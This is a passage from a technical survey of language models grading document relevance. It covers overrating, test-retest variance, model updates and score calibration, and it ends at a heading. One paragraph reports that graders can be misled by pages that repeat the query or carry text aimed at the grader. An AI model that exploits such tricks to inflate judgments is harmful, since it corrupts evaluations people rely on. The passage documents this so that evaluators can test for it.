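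*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how TREC repeated the comparison in 2025 with longer questions and newer models. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the question they answered. NIST assessors did the same for 22 topics. The two sets of grades again ranked the runs similarly overall but less similarly on single topics. Both put the same ten runs on top, with the same two in the lead. Within those ten, 11 of the 45 pairs were in the opposite order on NDCG@30 (a tau of 0.51), though the ten runs' scores under human grades range only from 0.63 to 0.69.

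### How often small models overrate

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured overrating in four small open models. They used variations of the UMBRELA prompt on passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, and asked for either a yes/no label or a grade from 0 to 3. These are the results for 2019:

| Model | Overrated (yes/no) | Overrated (0–3) | Underrated (0–3) | Mean bias (0–3) | Kappa (yes/no) | Kappa (0–3) |
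|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 50% | 12% | +0.56 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% | 62% | 8% | +0.74 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 54% | 10% | +0.56 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21% | 47% | 10% | +0.46 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Qwen-3-8B, the best of the four models, still overrated 47% of the passages on the four-level scale. On the 2020 data, the models overrated 45% to 67% of the passages and underrated 5% to 8%. Their confidence was about the same for wrong grades as for right ones.

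Part of the imbalance arises because a passage that deserves a 0 cannot be graded too low, so even random errors would produce more overrating than underrating in a pool of mostly irrelevant passages. Most of the errors were also fairly mild. Irrelevant passages often got a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3.

The yes/no figures look better mainly because two labels leave fewer ways to be wrong than four. Yu and colleagues found less overrating when they merged four-level grades into yes/no labels than when they asked for yes/no labels directly. So anyone who needs yes/no labels from a small model might do better to ask for grades from 0 to 3 and merge them.

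In a third test, the models had to choose the better of two passages that people had graded differently. Like Arabzadeh and Clarke, Yu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as a tie. Between 24% and 45% of pairs ended in a tie, depending on the model and the year. Nearly a third tied even when one passage was among the best and the other was irrelevant. When a model chose the same passage both times, it agreed with the human grades in 85% to 93% of cases. Yu and colleagues interpret the ties as a sign that the models overrate the worse passage, but a tendency to favour whichever passage comes first would also produce ties.

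The models in this study have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates don't apply to larger ones. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) reports a yes/no kappa of 0.50 for UMBRELA with GPT-4o on the 2019 data, compared with 0.42 for Qwen-3-8B. Both figures may be too high, since the published human grades could have been in the models' training data.

### Question words and length

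To find out what makes models overrate passages, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite them in four ways: in the active voice, in the passive voice, shorter and longer. Gemini also checked that the meaning hadn't changed, and the researchers dropped any passage that failed. Active and passive versions got almost identical grades. Shorter versions got lower grades from all four models.

When passages were lengthened, low grades tended to rise and high grades sometimes fell. Any inconsistent grader would show some of this pattern even if length didn't matter, since grades at either end of the 0–3 scale can only move toward the middle. The drop in grades when passages were summarized is better evidence that length matters, provided the summaries didn't omit part of the answer.

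They then added a single sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had graded 0. For the question "do goldfish grow", the sentence was one of these:

- an answer that avoids the words "goldfish" and "grow"
- a sentence that contains both words but doesn't answer the question
- the question itself.

The answer usually raised the grade to 1 or 2 and rarely to 3. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words. But under the rubric, a passage that contains the answer among unrelated material gets a 2, so only the 1s are clearly wrong.

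The other two sentences should have left the grade at 0. Adding the question's words alone raised many of Gemma's grades about as much as adding a real answer did, while Qwen's grades mostly stayed at 0. With the full question added, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust. Gemma would probably grade the echo page about cooked rice too high for the same reason.

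Larger models have had the same problem. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on passages from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks. On average, passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the question's words, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. When the researchers put the question into passages of random words, GPT-4 with a basic prompt gave about 26% of them a 3. GPT-4o almost always rejected the nonsense, but every model made more errors on real irrelevant passages with the question's words added. A page's author can also raise the page's grade by adding text meant to influence the grader.

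Most of the larger models in the study agreed with assessors about as well as people agree with each other, so a grader can have a good kappa and still be misled by irrelevant pages that repeat the question. A check on a new grader should include some of these pages.

The study also suggests that the prompt affects how leniently a model grades. Assessors had marked 33% of the passages as relevant. GPT-4o marked 32% with the basic prompt and 41% with a prompt based on Bing's, as UMBRELA's is. Some of UMBRELA's leniency may therefore come from its prompt rather than from GPT-4o.

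### When lenient grades still rank systems correctly

Overrating does little harm to a comparison of systems if it raises every score by a similar amount. Suppose three systems deserve scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. A grader that adds 0.10 to each leaves the order unchanged. But if it adds 0.22 to the third system and 0.10 to the others, perhaps because the third system finds pages that repeat the question, the worst system ranks first with 0.72.

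When Nelson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare 11 systems on four collections, its grades raised average NDCG relative to human labels by 0.1% to 51%, depending on the collection, but by fairly similar amounts for the systems within each collection. For NDCG@10, the model's grades and the human labels agreed on which system was better in 78% to 91% of pairs.

The grader and the human labels disagreed on 27 of the 220 pairs. In 20 of these, the order given by the human labels was uncertain, flipping more than 5% of the time when the researchers resampled the questions. That leaves seven clear disagreements, which is a good result for a company choosing a search system. The grader may still have been wrong about the other 20, because the human labels are too uncertain there to show which order is correct.

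Labels that agreed poorly with the human ones still gave fairly good rankings throughout the LLMJudge challenge. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) compared all 42 sets of model grades and found kappas from 0.06 to 0.29 and taus from 0.83 to 0.95. The set with the highest kappa had a tau of 0.90, and 24 of the other 41 sets had a higher tau. One grader based on Llama 3 8B had a kappa of zero for identifying passages that deserved a 3, but its tau was 0.94.

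Two studies from 2026 extend this evidence to Brazilian Portuguese. In the first, *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four experts graded documents of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts from 0 to 2. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 then graded the same 812 question-document pairs. The experts' averaged grades put 513 pairs at 0, but GPT-5-mini gave a 0 to only about 215.

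How closely the models' grades reproduced the human ranking of 15 search systems depended on the measure. When the models gave a short reason before each grade, tau for NDCG@10 was between 0.90 and 0.92, which meets the usual standard of 0.90. Tau was lower for precision at 10 (the share of the top ten documents that are relevant), at 0.79 to 0.87 across all prompts, and for recall at 10 (the share of all relevant documents that reach the top ten), at 0.77 to 0.85. Both measures treat a document as either relevant or not, and with only about 6.5 relevant documents per question, a few wrong labels can reorder the systems. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of the same keyword search, so the test was less varied than the number of systems suggests.

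The second study, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026), tested the decision model Jev on four collections. Jev's highest kappa, 0.82, came from a collection where a language model had produced the reference labels and an expert had reviewed them, so it isn't an independent comparison with people. The kappas for the Brazilian collections penalise large disagreements more than small ones, so they aren't comparable with the figures above. On the two collections with labels from human experts, kappa was 0.52 and 0.65, and tau was between 0.90 and 0.93.

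On the court's documents, Jev overrated more pairs (35%) than it underrated (10%), but on bills from the Chamber of Deputies it underrated more (20%) than it overrated (15%). The assessors of the bills may have been more generous. Either way, a correction based on one collection could make the grades worse on another.

### Tests of newer models

Most of the evidence on grading retrieved documents comes from small or older models. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Jev are the newest models with published comparisons on this task, and none was the strongest model available in 2026. Stronger models have been tested on grading answers or single claims. Those tests show how well a model can follow a rubric, but not whether it overrates irrelevant pages.

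Agreement with human assessors varies a lot between models and tasks. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports kappas of 0.82 to 0.88 between GPT-5.6-Sol and human annotators who sorted answers into three categories. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two authors scored 73 claims from 1 to 5. GPT-5 gave exactly the same score as the first author 56% of the time, almost as often as the second author did (58%). Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the first author 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 19%, because both gave much higher scores. All three models ranked the three systems in the same order as the first author, but a random ranking would match one time in six.

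Newer models can also be too strict. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with a majority vote of human annotators on answers to 30 questions. On completeness, the model was stricter in all seven cases where they differed. Even the direction of a newer model's bias is hard to predict, so evaluators have to measure it for each task.

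### How much people disagree

The four Brazilian experts gave the same grade to only 54% of the pairs. For 18%, at least one expert gave a 0 and another a 2. Kappa between any two experts ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. Some of the disagreement came from vague queries. One query was "rules of procedure", and the court has one set of rules for itself and another for its training institute. An expert who thought only of the court's own rules would reasonably mark the institute's as irrelevant.

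A fuller statement of what the searcher wants can help models too. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that models' labels matched human ones better when the prompt included one.

Disagreement between people limits how often any grader can agree with an assessor. Suppose each document is either relevant or not, and assessors make independent mistakes on 10% of documents. A perfect grader would agree with an assessor only 90% of the time. A grader that made independent mistakes at the same rate as a person would agree 82% of the time, as would a second assessor. If a grader agreed with one assessor on 98% of documents, it would have to be repeating that person's mistakes, perhaps because it had seen the labels in training.

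The comparison changes if the reference is a majority vote. A vote of three such assessors is wrong on only 2.8% of documents, so a grader that is wrong on 10% would agree with it 88% of the time. This is higher than the 82% agreement between two people, although the grader is no better than either of them. The drug discovery study found this kind of result and warns against reading too much into it.

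The choice of assessor also matters. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82% of claims and with another on 94%. The annotators labelled different claims, but part of the gap arose because the first accepted borderline claims that the model rejected. Single assessors can also rank systems poorly. Fernandes and colleagues ranked the 15 systems by each expert's grades alone. For two of the four experts, this ranking had a tau of only 0.54 with the ranking from the averaged grades, lower than for any of the models. Those two experts had skipped around 90 to 100 pairs, which probably explains some of the difference.

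A second language model is a poor substitute for a second human assessor, because models tend to make the same mistakes. On the Brazilian pairs, kappa was 0.63 to 0.91 between model graders, but only 0.32 to 0.53 between models and experts. If two models give a page a 2, the same matching words may have misled both.

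## Measuring how much scores change between runs

Evaluators who compare a model with human assessors usually collect one grade per document from the model. Some of those grades would change if the model graded the same documents again. Evaluators have to run the grader several times on the same input to find out how many grades change and by how much.

### How to run the test

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the rubric and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, used a language model to judge posts retrieved for users of the social network Threads. They treat all these settings, plus any cut-off, as one measuring instrument, because a check on one combination may not hold for another.
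2. Pick documents from every grade, including borderline ones. A sample of obvious zeros makes any grader look steady.
3. Turn off response caching, or the service may simply return a stored answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend at least three runs.
4. Report the flip rate, the spread for each document and an agreement coefficient.

Suppose a grader scores the four pages about cooked rice five times each:

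| Page | Grades in five runs | Flip rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage guide | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Recipe | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 20% | 0.45 |
| Echo page | 0, 1, 0, 2, 0 | 40% | 0.89 |
| Raw-rice page | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 0 |

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines the flip rate as the share of runs whose grade differs from the page's most common grade. The average flip rate here is 15%. A flip from 0 to 1 counts the same as a flip from 0 to 3, so the standard deviation is needed to show how far the grades move.

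Other studies count changes differently. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports the share of items whose outcome changes between two runs, while *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) defines exact consistency as the share of items with the same score in all three runs. These measures can give different figures for the same grader. If a grader gives a page its usual grade 80% of the time and one other grade the rest of the time, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs will disagree 32% of the time and three runs will not all match 48% of the time.

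Krippendorff's alpha summarises the whole table in one number:

alpha = 1 − (average disagreement between grades of the same page / average disagreement between any two grades in the table)

An alpha of 1 means that the runs always agree. An alpha of 0 means that two grades of the same page differ as much as two grades picked at random. If disagreement is the squared difference between two grades, it averages 0.5 within a page and 2.2 overall, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/2.2, or 0.77. The ordinal version of alpha bases the distance between two grades on how many of the grades in the data lie between them, so it doesn't assume equal steps between grades. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) cites a convention that an alpha of 0.67 is acceptable and 0.80 is good.

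Alpha also depends on the choice of documents. Without the storage guide, it would fall from 0.77 to 0.05, although the other three pages would keep the same grades. Those pages deserve similar grades, so even small changes between runs are large compared with the differences between the pages. Two graders' alphas are therefore comparable only if they come from the same documents.

### Random sampling and server arithmetic

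Random sampling, small numerical differences on the provider's servers, prompt edits and model updates can each change the score of an unchanged document. Changing one at a time separates their effects. For example, repeated runs at temperature 0 remove random sampling, so any remaining variation on the same day with the same prompt probably comes from the servers.

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. Temperature controls how often it chooses the less likely ones. At temperature 1 it samples in proportion to the probabilities, and at 0 it should always choose the most likely one.

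In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At temperature 1, the average flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because each model had flip rates above 20% on eight questions, which raised the averages. In ten further runs at temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one question.

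These rates are probably higher than a document grader's would be. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and randomised their order between runs, so a preference for whichever answer came first would also show up as flips. The models also scored each answer alone, from 1 to 10, which is closer to grading documents. Those scores typically varied by about 0.6 points between runs. Only 58% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores, and 77% in GPT-4.1-mini's, came from differences between answers. These shares are low partly because most answers deserved about a 9.

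Flips at temperature 0 can come from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If it keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when it adds from left to right, but to 1,010 when it adds the two 4s first. Hosted models process many users' requests together in batches, and batch size can affect the order. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. Yagubyan suggests this explanation but didn't test it.

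Stronger models vary at temperature 0 too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three models graded 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale of 0 to 10. Each model graded every essay three times at temperature 0, with a different random seed each time.

| Model | Alpha across three runs | Average standard deviation per essay |
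|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.945 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.877 | 0.39 |

GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for one essay had a standard deviation of 1.16 points, higher than its average suggests. Fifteen essays are too few to rank the models, and all three alphas are high partly because the essays vary widely in quality.

Results from other tasks vary widely. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs at temperature 0. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) got alphas of only 0.27 to 0.56 from three open models on a set of chat questions. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same judgment in all three runs on 61% of cases. On a set of summaries, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 rated coherence consistently but not fluency, so each criterion in a rubric needs its own consistency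 check.

High consistency can also be a sign that a grader uses too few score levels. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5. Such a grader can repeat its scores on every run because most differences in quality don't affect them.

### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

Yorke's experiment used Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers three times on the same day, at temperature 0 and with a fixed model version. The overall scores, on a scale where 50 is a draw, were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Yet the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21.2% of the prompts between any two runs.

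The average barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. Similarly, if the random errors in individual document grades are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.45, the error in the average of 500 grades has a standard deviation of only 0.02.

Even the small change in the average can affect a model's rank when other models have similar scores. Yorke ranked the three results against published scores for 27 other models, and the tested model came 11th, 7th and 11th.

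The unstable verdicts were mostly close calls. A rerun changed the outcome 43% of the time when a separate run had scored the prompt as an exact tie, and about 5% of the time when that run had shown a strong preference. A document grader would probably vary most on pages that fall between two grades.

Unstable grades matter more in training, where each grade is used as a reward. Suppose a policy makes four equally good attempts, and the grader gives each its usual grade 86% of the time. In 45% of such groups, at least one attempt will get a different grade, and the training update will favor some attempts over others as if they differed in quality.

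#### Prompt edits

Since reruns alone change many verdicts, the effect of a prompt edit has to be measured against them. Yorke also ran each edited prompt at least twice, and subtracted the average rate of change between unchanged reruns of the default and edited prompts:

| Edit to the default prompt | Outcomes changed | Excess over reruns | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | 23.3% | 3.8 points | +0.5 |
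| Put accuracy first | 26.9% | 6.7 points | −0.5 |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 28.2 points | −4.1 |

Without the subtraction, putting accuracy first would seem to have changed more than a quarter of the verdicts, but most of those would have changed anyway. The same problem affects Yagubyan's test of two equivalent prompts, in which the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. The model may have been evenly split on some of those five, in which case another 20 runs of the same prompt could also have produced a different majority.

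The prompt that asked for a verdict without reasoning was much more repeatable, with only 5.6% of its outcomes changing on a rerun. But it also produced ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%, and left out several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, a grader that writes a comment before its score may well vary more than one that returns only a number, so the two formats need separate tests.

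Changes to a document's layout can also affect grading. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on answers and essays with added blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. On most of the benchmarks, these edits caused more errors than paraphrasing did. Each test used about ten items, so a single item could shift a result by about ten percentage points. The finding is worth checking on retrieved web pages, because text extraction software often leaves stray spaces and line breaks.

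### Averaging and severity

Averaging several runs reduces random error. The reliability of an average of k runs is:

reliability = item variance / (item variance + error variance / k)

Item variance measures how much the grader's long-run average score differs between documents. Error variance measures how much a single document's score changes between runs. With an item variance of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2, the reliability of one run is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80. Averaging four runs divides the error variance by four, to 0.05, and raises reliability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) = 0.94.

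The formula assumes that the errors in different runs are independent. If a grader at temperature 0 returns the same score every time, there is nothing to average. Nor does the formula allow for severity, which is a grader's steady tendency to score higher or lower than the reference. If the grader above also scores every document half a grade too low, its average gets more reliable with more runs but stays wrong:

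| Runs | Reliability | Random error (standard deviation) | Severity | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.22 | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.11 | −0.5 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.04 | −0.5 | 0.50 |

The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared severity and the squared random error. It can't fall below 0.5, however many times the grader runs.

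Averaging can even make some decisions worse. Suppose a search agent keeps pages that score at least 2, and the severe grader gives an average score of 1.8 to a page that deserves 2.3. If the random errors follow a bell curve, the agent keeps the page about a third of the time when it uses a single run, but only about 4% of the time when it averages 16 runs.

#### The essay-scoring audit

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured severity and random error together. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods before data collection began. Twelve models graded 977 Brazilian essays three times each at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English essays.

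On the Brazilian essays, nine of the models reached a reliability of 0.80 with one run and the other three needed two. The variance in the scores breaks down like this:

- 14,552 came from differences between essays.
- 7,764 came from lasting differences between models, including severity and disagreements about particular essays.
- 1,877 came from changes between runs.

Averaging three runs of one model would reduce the last figure to 626 and leave the second unchanged. Setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the model, but changed average scores by at most nine points.

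On average, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays 30 points above the human reference, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it. The reference scores came from essay-correction websites and may be too high or too low, but that doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the two models. All 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. Choosing a grader by correlation alone would miss the gap, because adding a constant to every score or subtracting one doesn't change the correlation.

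The models' severity also varied with essay quality. They were harsher on better essays in two of the four English essay sets and more lenient on them in another. Assuming the same half-grade offset for every document is therefore a simplification, and calibrating the scores may take more than adding a constant.

Dalerci and colleagues found a similar pattern in a benchmark for the German public sector. They had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times, and its scores varied even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. But the spread between three models was two to four times as large as that between GPT-4o mini's runs. When the models judged whether answers were faithful to a source, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score on 90% of items because it required the source to state a causal link explicitly.

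Other biases can also persist across repeated runs. Norman and colleagues had 16 models judge pairs of answers several times at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet it favoured one position over the other by about 69% to 31% when each pair appeared in both orders.

### Model updates

A new model version can change a grader's severity overnight. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

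| Change of model | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A drop of 133 points equals 0.4 of a grade on a scale from 0 to 3. A team that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two evaluations could easily mistake the drop for a decline in its search system. It is hard to guess which way an update will move scores, since the two Sonnet updates moved them in opposite directions.

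Regrading a fixed set of documents on a schedule and after every update helps detect shifts in scores. In simulations based on the essay scores, regrading 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

These model changes were all announced, but providers can also update a model without changing its name. There is less evidence on how much that affects scores, and Norman and colleagues list it as an open question. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 under an undated model name in May and again in August, and about 19% of outcomes changed. Same-day runs of the dated version in October differed by 21%, so the 19% is no sign of a silent update. Without the same-day runs, it could have been mistaken for one.

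### Retrieved documents

Few published studies test repeated runs on retrieved documents. The closest examples are Bing's routine relabelling and three runs that, according to Rahmani and colleagues, one team submitted to the LLMJudge challenge to check reproducibility. Neither is a detailed study of how often individual grades change.

Evidence from essays and answers is only a rough guide to how much document grades will change between runs. Most pools contain many obviously irrelevant pages, so the average flip rate for documents may be lower than in Yagubyan's close comparisons. The rate could be much higher than that average among pages graded 1 or 2, and a policy in training may produce many such pages. Evaluations should therefore report the flip rate separately for each grade.

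A team can run its own test for about $10. Grading 50 documents from each of the four grades five times takes 1,000 calls, at the one cent each that Faggioli and colleagues paid for GPT-3.5. If 20% of the 50 documents in a grade change score between two runs, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. That is enough to tell a fairly steady grader from a very unstable one, but not to choose between two similar prompts.

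## Calibrating ordinal scores

Running a grader again won't correct a steady tendency to score too high, but comparing its scores with human grades shows what each score is worth. The earlier example of 100 documents, which an assessor and a grader both scored, gives these figures:

| Grader's score | Documents | Average human grade | Share the assessor gave a 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 0.15 | 3% |
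| 1 | 31 | 0.65 | 13% |
| 2 | 19 | 1.53 | 58% |
| 3 | 16 | 2.25 | 88% |

Documents that this grader scores 2 have an average human grade of about 1.5. If the grader were calibrated, that average would be 2. For a probability of relevance, calibration means, for example, that assessors judge 80% of the documents given a probability of 0.8 to be relevant. On TREC's Deep Learning data, "relevant" usually means a grade of 2 or 3.

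### The mean instead of the most likely grade

Before a language model writes a grade, it gives a probability to each grade it could write. Most graders report only the most likely one. When the model's software exposes the probabilities, evaluators can use all of them:

1. Read the log-likelihood s of each allowed grade, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it.
2. Convert these into probabilities that add up to 1, by dividing exp(s) for each grade by the sum of exp(s) over all the grades.
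3. Multiply each grade by its probability and add up the results to get the mean.

Suppose a grader gives two documents these probabilities:

| Document | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Most likely grade | Mean | Probability of a 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Both documents get a 1 if we use only the most likely grade, but their means are almost a full grade apart. The mean treats the steps between grades as equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. The last column is better for a yes/no decision.

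Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four models on pairs of answers with known human preferences. The mean of the model's score distribution was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and test data. When Llama 3.1 8B scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. The most likely scores were tied for 35% of the pairs, each of which counted as half correct, and the mean picked the right answer in 69% of those pairs.

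The mean also works better for ranking documents. In *Beyond Yes and No*, ranking by the mean of three relevance levels gave an NDCG@10 of 0.499, compared with 0.399 for the level the model wrote. When Zhuang and colleagues repeated the comparison with FLAN-UL2, the gap was smaller (0.474 to 0.440) because they left tied documents in the order of the original keyword search. On a scale of 0 to 4, the model's written grades varied more and the gap almost disappeared (0.485 to 0.481). The mean seems to help most when a grader gives many documents the same grade.

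Two other studies of answers and other generated text support using the mean. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the mean usually agreed better with human scores than the most likely score did. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the scores a model gave two answers separately contradicted its choice between them. With Llama 3.1 70B, using means reduced the rate from 23.3% to 14.9%, but the study also switched to a finer scale, so the mean may account for only part of the drop.

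Asking for reasoning first reduces the benefit of using the mean score. In the first study, GPT-4o's probabilities were less spread out after it had written an explanation, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. When models scored single answers, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 percentage points on average, but raised the accuracy of the most likely score by only 1.4 points. A document grader that writes a comment before its score may have the same problem, because the comment largely settles the score. Asking for the score first and the comment in a second call would avoid this, but the score would then lose any benefit of the reasoning.

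### Confidence and error

People can't always find a grader's wrong grades by checking only those to which it gave a low probability. In their study of overrating in small models, Yu and colleagues compared the probability that each model gave its chosen grade when it was right and when it was wrong. On the 2019 data, Qwen-3-8B's average was 0.977 for passages it correctly called relevant and 0.976 for those it wrongly called relevant. Gemma's average was slightly higher when it was wrong (0.989) than when it was right (0.987).

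The models were just as confident when they contradicted themselves. In about 75% of the cases where a model changed its preference between two passages after they swapped places, its confidence was above 0.95 both times. Checking only the uncertain grades would therefore miss most errors, although averages like these could hide a few low-confidence grades worth checking.

With probabilities this extreme, the mean stays close to the most likely grade. Probabilities of 0.98 on grade 1 and 0.02 on grade 2 give a mean of 1.02. The extra 0.02 can still break a tie between documents with the same most likely grade, even though 0.98 doesn't mean a 98% chance that the grade is right.

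Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, got better results with a different measure of confidence. They asked two Claude 3 models whether a product matched a shopping query, and had them rate their confidence by choosing one of six phrases from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". They converted the phrases into numbers from 0.5 to 1 and, for products judged irrelevant, subtracted the number from 1. Most relevant products scored at least 0.5, and most irrelevant ones 0.4 or less. *PRECISE* calls the scores well calibrated, but these results show only that they separate relevant products from irrelevant ones, not that 80% of the products scored 0.8 are relevant. The task was also easier than TREC's, because the test data left out partial matches such as substitutes.

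In November 2026, Zhuang and colleagues compared probabilities from the decision model Jev with human grades on the 2021 Deep Learning data. The probabilities were too extreme, although Jev's vendor promises that they are calibrated. Assessors had marked as relevant only 66% of the passages to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9. Jev gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to 1,006 of the 2,786 passages, and was wrong on 158 of those.

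### Correcting scores with human labels

The simplest correction is a monotone map, which replaces each score with a corrected value and never gives a higher score a lower value. Isotonic regression fits such a map in three steps:

1. Group the human-labelled documents by the grader's score.
2. Average the human grades in each group.
3. Wherever a higher score has a lower average than the score below it, merge the two groups and give both their joint average.

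In the example of 100 documents, the averages already rise from 0.15 to 2.25, so the third step changes nothing and the table can be used as the map. Merging matters more when the scores are means, because they take many different values, with few documents at each.

Platt scaling does the same job for probabilities with only two parameters:

corrected p = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

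The slope a makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and b moves them all up or down. For example, a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 change 0.99 to 0.86, 0.9 to 0.65 and 0.5 to 0.38.

Zhuang and colleagues fitted these two numbers on 2,257 human labels from 2019 and applied them to the 2021 data, which used a new collection of passages. They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for relevant, 0 for not), so lower is better. Jev's score fell from 0.213 to 0.147. Correcting each wording of the question separately also removed most of the effect of rewording, leaving the Brier scores within 0.01 of each other.

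The correction didn't transfer reliably to other subjects. On four collections that included news and COVID-19 research, the same map worsened Jev's average Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214. Part of the problem may be the definition of relevance, since a grade of 1 counted as relevant on those collections. Either way, fitting the map requires labels from the collection where it will be used, under the same definition of relevance.

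Calibrated probabilities can also help a search agent decide how many documents to keep. Zhuang and colleagues chose the number with the highest expected F1, a measure that rewards keeping relevant documents and penalises keeping irrelevant ones:

expected F1 for the top k = 2 × (sum of the top k probabilities) / (k + sum of all probabilities)

Suppose five documents have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 2. Keeping one document gives an estimated F1 of 1.8 / 3, or 0.60. Keeping two gives 0.75 and keeping three gives 0.72, so the agent should keep two. With Jev's corrected probabilities, this rule reached an average F1 of 0.638 on the 2021 data, compared with 0.506 for always keeping ten documents.

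#### Why the order stays the same

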